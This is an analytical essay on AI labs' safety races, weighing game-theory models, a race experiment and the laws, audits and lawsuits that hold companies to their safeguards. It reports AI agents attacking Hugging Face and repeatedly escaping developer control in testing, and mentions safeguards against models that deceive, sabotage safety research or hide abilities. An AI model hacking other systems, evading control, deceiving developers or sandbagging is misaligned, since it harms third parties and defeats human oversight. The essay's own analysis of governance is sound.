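Real labs also face this choice more than once. Suppose each lab in the original game keeps the safeguard until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A lab that drops it first gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so both can keep the safeguard if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This works only if a lab notices when its rival drops the safeguard, which is difficult when companies loosen rules without announcing it.

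An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues that the usual payoffs leave out the danger to the winner. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from a catastrophe, and p the chance that building the most powerful AI causes one. A lab that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − p)W − pD, while pausing gives it 0. Building alone is therefore better than pausing only if p is below W/(W + D), which is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Above that limit, each lab prefers to pause if it is sure the other will too, so the labs mainly need a way to verify each other's conduct.

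That objection is a good one for promises to pause, because an AI catastrophe could also kill the people who run the labs, but it is weak for most other safeguards. For example, xAI's owners were not among the victims when Grok edited photographs to undress women. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms to third parties, especially delayed or hard-to-trace ones. The prisoner's dilemma is usually the better description for safeguards against such harms.

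### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting safety.

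Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety. Once there are enough teams to push s below 1, doubling their number halves the winner's safety.

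Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, which makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Having more teams, or teams that know more about each other's capabilities, usually raises the risk here. When the leading team can see a rival close behind, it cuts safety precautions to stay ahead. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. And if neither skill nor enmity between teams matters much, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

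The model describes a single race in which the winner takes everything and only the winner's safety matters. The teams have no customers and cannot respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms adjust their speed continuously. In their model, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leader gets ahead of safety research. If the hazard is low, the firms only race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. In contrast to the earlier model's result on information, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

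The two results conflict less than they seem to, because information plays a different role in each. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams use it to judge how close the race is, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use it to respond when a rival speeds up. AI companies release models every few months and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits them better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the older result on the number of competitors, finding that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

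### Why a voluntary pledge may not hold

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, while its spending on safety stays fixed. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, but the lab takes into account only a third of the hazard its speed adds.

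When all three labs race, each spends half its computing power on capability research. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut this research to almost nothing, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%.

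In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace would not hold. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083, and at the slower pace another month lowers it by only 0.0025. Every lab would therefore gain by speeding up again. If one lab kept the pledge, its two rivals would cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop just over a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 does not slow the race in this model either, because it calls for audits but sets no limit on speed.

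The exact figures deserve little weight. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research, so the speed of the race is an assumption. In the model, the labs also earn nothing from customers during the race. The problem with pledges depends less on these choices, because it arises whenever a lab gains from a lead and bears only part of the risk. Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that a company will sometimes hold back alone, but the pauses with a stated length lasted only weeks.

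### An experiment with real players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited players online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company that chooses between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more money that round. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 units, worth £2.

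Unsafe choices put only the winner at risk of losing all earnings from the race. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 players from 172 pairs.

Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the rate would differ between the two higher levels and that players' willingness to gamble would affect it, but the data supported neither prediction. The game's design may explain why raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no difference. Against a rival who always played safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the large prize, and that choice carried only a 10% risk even when the maximum was 90%.

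The clearest influence on a player's choice was the rival's last move. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, depending on the statistical model. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing it to about 65% to 70%.

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, but this evidence is much weaker than their title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result barely passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.048) and failed it when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The findings about falling behind and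 about the rival's last move both come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

These percentages cannot be reliably applied to companies. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. The players risked only their own small winnings, while an AI company's mistakes often hurt other people. They also saw each other's choices after every round, whereas a company may never learn that a rival has shortened its tests.

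Copying a rival is more plausible outside the laboratory because companies have written policies that allow for it. Stelling and colleagues point out that even before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protections. The evidence that companies take more risk when they fall behind is mixed. Google accepted more risk in 2023 when ChatGPT had overtaken it, but OpenAI dropped its review of applications in the same months, while it was in the lead.

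### The case that safety pays

Competition can also make products safer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome of a race. Tsoy (2026) models this effect formally in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the model, a developer sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers for it. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

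The developer, however, may spend too little on safety, because its fees capture only part of what the agencies gain from a safer model. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy's analysis gives good reason to expect businesses to pay for a chatbot that does not embarrass them, but it offers little insight into safeguards that protect strangers.

The cases offer some support for the idea that safety is good for business. Investors helped stop OpenAI's plan for erotica, Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a delay, and some of Anthropic's employees joined because of its reputation for responsibility. These examples only involve investors and staff, though. There is much less evidence that customers choose a developer for its safeguards, and OpenAI's survey on watermarks suggested the opposite.

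### Loosening as correction

Some early rules were crude, and companies were right to change them. The changes to the limit on the length of GPT-3's answers and to the image filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 look like corrections, because in each case the company identified a specific fault and fixed it.

Correcting mistakes is a less convincing explanation for the changes to safety frameworks. A crude rule may be too loose as easily as too strict, so companies that were only fixing mistakes should have tightened many rules as well. Yet three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened commitments. Stelling and colleagues also gave the frameworks low scores, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility that the first versions were too strict overall.

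A company that corrects a bad rule also has good reason to announce it, but companies described weakenings less clearly than improvements. Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger partly to specialisation, which kept any one part of NASA from seeing the whole picture. Changelog writers may likewise not know about every edit, but then they should miss improvements as often as weakenings. Other researchers describe organisations that display one set of rules and work by another, and these would tend to hide bad news in particular. That explanation fits the difference in clarity better, though only on Zhu's strict reading.

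### Cases without a race

Rivals' launches do not explain every loosened safeguard. OpenAI relaxed DALL·E 2's rule on sharing faces before its rivals had opened to the public, and Anthropic cited bad design as its reason for lengthening the interval between tests in 2024.

Companies have also tightened safeguards under pressure from rivals. Most of these cases fit the small game. OpenAI's rules for teenagers and xAI's limits on Grok followed lawsuits or investigations, which act like the game's penalty. Google's text watermark and Moonshot's removal of hacking material cost the companies little, like the game's cheap safeguard.

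Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two limits for the Pentagon fits the race argument badly, because refusing was expensive and the company knew that other suppliers would take the work. A game-theory model of the race can explain the refusal only if Anthropic's leaders cared about the limits for their own sake or expected their reputation to be worth more than the contract. Either may be true, but anyone who chooses the payoffs after seeing the outcome can make the model fit every case. Testing the race argument properly requires measuring what a safeguard costs before the company decides whether to keep it. Among these cases, only OpenAI's watermark survey comes close to doing that.

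## Laws, outside auditors and lawsuits that hold companies to their safeguards

A penalty makes a company keep a safeguard only if somebody is likely to notice a breach and the penalty costs more than the safeguard. Regulators, federal officials, outside evaluators and courts have begun to check on AI companies. They differ in what they can see, what they can impose, and whether they hold a company to their own standards or only to its current promises.

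### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
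- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a summary of its assessment of each new model's catastrophic risks by the day it releases the model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its own use of its models, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

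The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The company still decides most of what its framework contains. It has to describe how it sets thresholds, applies protections and uses outside evaluators, but the law does not fix a threshold or demand a particular protection. A company that finds one of its rules inconvenient can replace it and publish its reasons. Anthropic did this less than eight weeks after the law took effect, when it dropped its main promise to pause. The 30 days also run from the change itself, so a company could arguably release a model under a looser rule before the public had seen that rule. (A court might answer that only the published framework counts.)

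SB 53 is stricter about the timing of reports. If it had been in force, Google's 22-day delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been illegal, provided the model was large enough for the law to cover. The law exempts models offered mainly for development or evaluation, but Google would have had to show that this applied.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Late amendments lowered the cap from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 20 minutes. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a breach that involved several models might cost more. But a single fine would matter little to a company that expected to gain a large customer.

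Detecting violations is also a weak point. An earlier draft, described by the California State Assembly, required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The attorney general therefore depends heavily on tips. The law bars companies from punishing employees who report a violation if those employees work on the most serious risks, and it requires large companies to give them an anonymous internal channel. Attorney General Rob Bonta has also been expanding his office's AI expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

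### Alleged breaches of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

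OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this in the model's system card. It said its tests and Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

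OpenAI's defence has two weaknesses. The company admits that it has no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests, so it could have treated the ability as present, as Anthropic did when it was unsure about Opus 4. OpenAI also published its interpretation of the rule alongside the model, after deciding to release the model. A duty to follow a framework means little if the company can decide what the framework means as it applies it. SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

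Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI a second time, saying it had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on the danger of losing control of them. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes this complaint. As far as is publicly known, California has not imposed any penalty under SB 53.

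The law also did not cover the year's most serious incident, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Companies have to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. They have to report that a model deceived its developer only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake.

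OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but called for a stronger version in August 2026. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, and that calling for them could help the company look responsible after the Hugging Face attack. Both motives are plausible, but a company that finds safeguards expensive also has a legitimate reason to want its rivals to pay for their own, and the current law already exempts most start-ups.

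### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. Illinois has since passed a law on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act applies to the developers of the most capable models, and most of them have signed a voluntary Code of Practice for complying with it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter.

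| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who checks | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
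| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Changes to a framework | Published and justified within 30 days | Much the same | Recorded with reasons, and sent to the AI Office |

The EU fine is for breaking the AI Act, since the Code is voluntary. It is the only one of these penalties that could seriously hurt a large developer. If OpenAI's revenue in every quarter matched that of the second quarter of 2026, a fine of 3% of its annual revenue would be about $800 million.

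The Code also limits which risks a company can stop assessing. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks in its own framework in April 2025. Three months later the EU published the Code, which names "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and OpenAI signed it. OpenAI can still decide how much of this risk is acceptable, but it must assess the risk and defend its conclusion to a regulator. The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators. The AI Office has had the power to fine for only a few months, so it is too early to say how strictly it will judge companies' assessments.

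All these rules mostly hold a company to what its commitments currently say. They make it riskier to ignore a promise and more embarrassing to withdraw one, but a company can avoid both problems by promising less. Published justifications can also be unclear. On Zhu's strict reading, companies left about two thirds of material changes unclear in the accounts they published after SB 53 took effect.

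Congress could also override state laws such as California's SB 53, and some industry groups and Republican lawmakers want it to. But Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a judge refused to suspend a different California disclosure law, on training data, while xAI challenges it in court.

### Federal control over releases

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a model much faster than any of these laws could. President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after the company had released Claude Fable 5.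 Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Disobeying such an order costs far more than a fine under SB 53. Anthropic took in over $11.5 billion in the second quarter. If the two models brought in even a tenth of that revenue, and no customer switched to an older model, 19 days without them cost the company about $240 million.

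Officials can use this power to enforce a safeguard, but it does not hold companies to their own commitments. A company can rewrite its whole framework without triggering the power, and it can lose its product even if it follows the framework exactly. The public also does not know what a developer must do to pass. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. In February, the administration punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions, so developers have reason to wonder whether officials will reward caution.

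Thirty days of early access would give government testers far more time than outside groups have sometimes had, and a tester who can delay a launch is harder to ignore. GPT-5.6's limited release shows that the government can get a delay without a formal order, but outsiders don't have enough information to judge whether the delay made the model safer.

### The accord of 29 September

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. Each company is to set up "robust internal controls" and hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board is to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. The controls should monitor a model's abilities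 and keep it from breaking into other systems (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump did say he would appoint somebody to oversee it and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

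The design borrows from financial auditing, where a company also chooses and pays its auditor. That system relies on detailed accounting standards, licensed auditors and regulators who can punish both the company and the auditor. The accord has none of these. An auditor can check whether a company's controls work as intended, but if the controls are weak by design, a favourable report may reassure people more than it should. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

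### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The clearest progress since the accord has been in outside evaluation. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
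|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each group |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Each group publishes independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | Not among the announced terms | OpenAI can request one |

Anthropic's terms for METR are stronger on paper, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has admitted more groups, with different specialities, but a group that works within an agreed scope may never see a problem just outside it. Even if a company can only request a delay in publication, an evaluator that hopes to keep its access will find the request hard to refuse, and a warning loses much of its value if it comes out after the launch.

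Unlike testers with a few days' access, people who work inside a company can see how it uses models before release and whether it followed its own procedures. METR works in both companies, so it can also compare their practices, as far as its confidentiality terms allow.

When a bank examiner finds something wrong, the public agency the examiner works for can order changes, fine the bank or, in the worst case, help to close it, but METR can only publish a report. No American law requires either company to keep the evaluators, so their access depends on the company's goodwill. They have been at work for only weeks, which is too little time to show whether an unfavourable report would delay a profitable release.

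### Deception claims and California's suit

Consumer protection law can make it legally risky for a company to break a voluntary promise. A company that tells customers it tests its models in secure conditions, but doesn't, may have deceived them, even if no law required the tests. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count each misleading communication separately. At that rate, 400 violations would bring $1 million in penalties, as much as the largest single fine under SB 53.

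California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite signs that the safeguards were inadequate.

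The complaint blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is one side's accusation, but some evidence from inside the company supports it. According to Duball, The New York Times reported in September, based on company emails, that OpenAI's executives had pushed for faster model testing without the necessary security checks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first argument is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it does not answer the charge of deception, because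 rivals' problems with their agents cannot show that OpenAI described its own precautions accurately.

The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on anything the company promised. If the state wins this claim, a judge could order specific changes in how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI could not drop those changes on its own, as it can drop commitments from its framework. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

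So far the investigation has mainly produced information. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the state says came from OpenAI (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). But the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with mostly public material and refusing to describe all the incidents. If that is true, even a prosecutor with the power to subpoena can struggle to find out what happened.

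Other authorities are relying on similar laws. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026 for deceptive trade practices and blamed the harms on a "quest to win the AI arms race". In January 2026, California's Attorney General ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexual deepfakes, under laws that apply regardless of xAI's own policies (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

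Deception claims give companies an incentive to say less about their safeguards, because doing so can reduce their legal risk. The nuisance claim and the rules on sexual images do not create this incentive.

### Wrongful-death suits

Families who sue after a death ask for damages, so a missing safeguard can cost a company money, but they have to show that the company's conduct helped cause the death. Like the Raine family, other plaintiffs say OpenAI released GPT-4o too early. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports seven such suits filed in November 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also attributes the short tests to competition.

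If a jury agreed that short testing contributed to a death, every developer would have to weigh an earlier launch against the damages it might owe. The threat of damages can affect OpenAI and its rivals even before a verdict. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share offering that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball notes. OpenAI introduced parental controls soon after the Raine family sued, and Character.AI settled. Judgments will take much longer. In March 2026 OpenAI was still arguing about which court should go first, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026).

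Damages work best when a harm has an identifiable victim and the company can pay. They deter catastrophes much less, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $1.4 trillion, roughly the valuation OpenAI was reported to be seeking in September, would have an expected loss of at most $14 billion, about a seventh of the expected harm. Lawsuits also come after the damage, which is too late if the damage is irreversible.

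### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

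A court order against all five companies would solve the problem that defeats voluntary pauses, because no company would have to stop alone. But it would not bind developers elsewhere, and a judge may well think that legislators should make a decision this large. California law also lets private parties bring such a claim only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and the main harm here has not happened yet. So far the case has produced publicity but no ruling. Using the leaders' warnings against them may also lead other executives to keep their fears to themselves.

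### The danger of freezing poor safeguards

Some of the safeguards that companies dropped were bad, such as Anthropic's three-month testing schedule and the image filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0. If a law had required them, the companies might have had to keep them for years. Numbers in a law can also go out of date. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer. California's Department of Technology must therefore review the law's definitions every year from 2027, although it can only recommend changes.

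This objection is strong against laws that prescribe technical details but weaker against laws that control how a company changes its own rules. For example, a law could let a company tighten a safeguard immediately but make it publish any loosening 30 days before relying on it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under such a law, it would have had to meet the old standard or delay the launch by about three weeks. The law would have delayed Anthropic's sensible change to its testing schedule by only a month.
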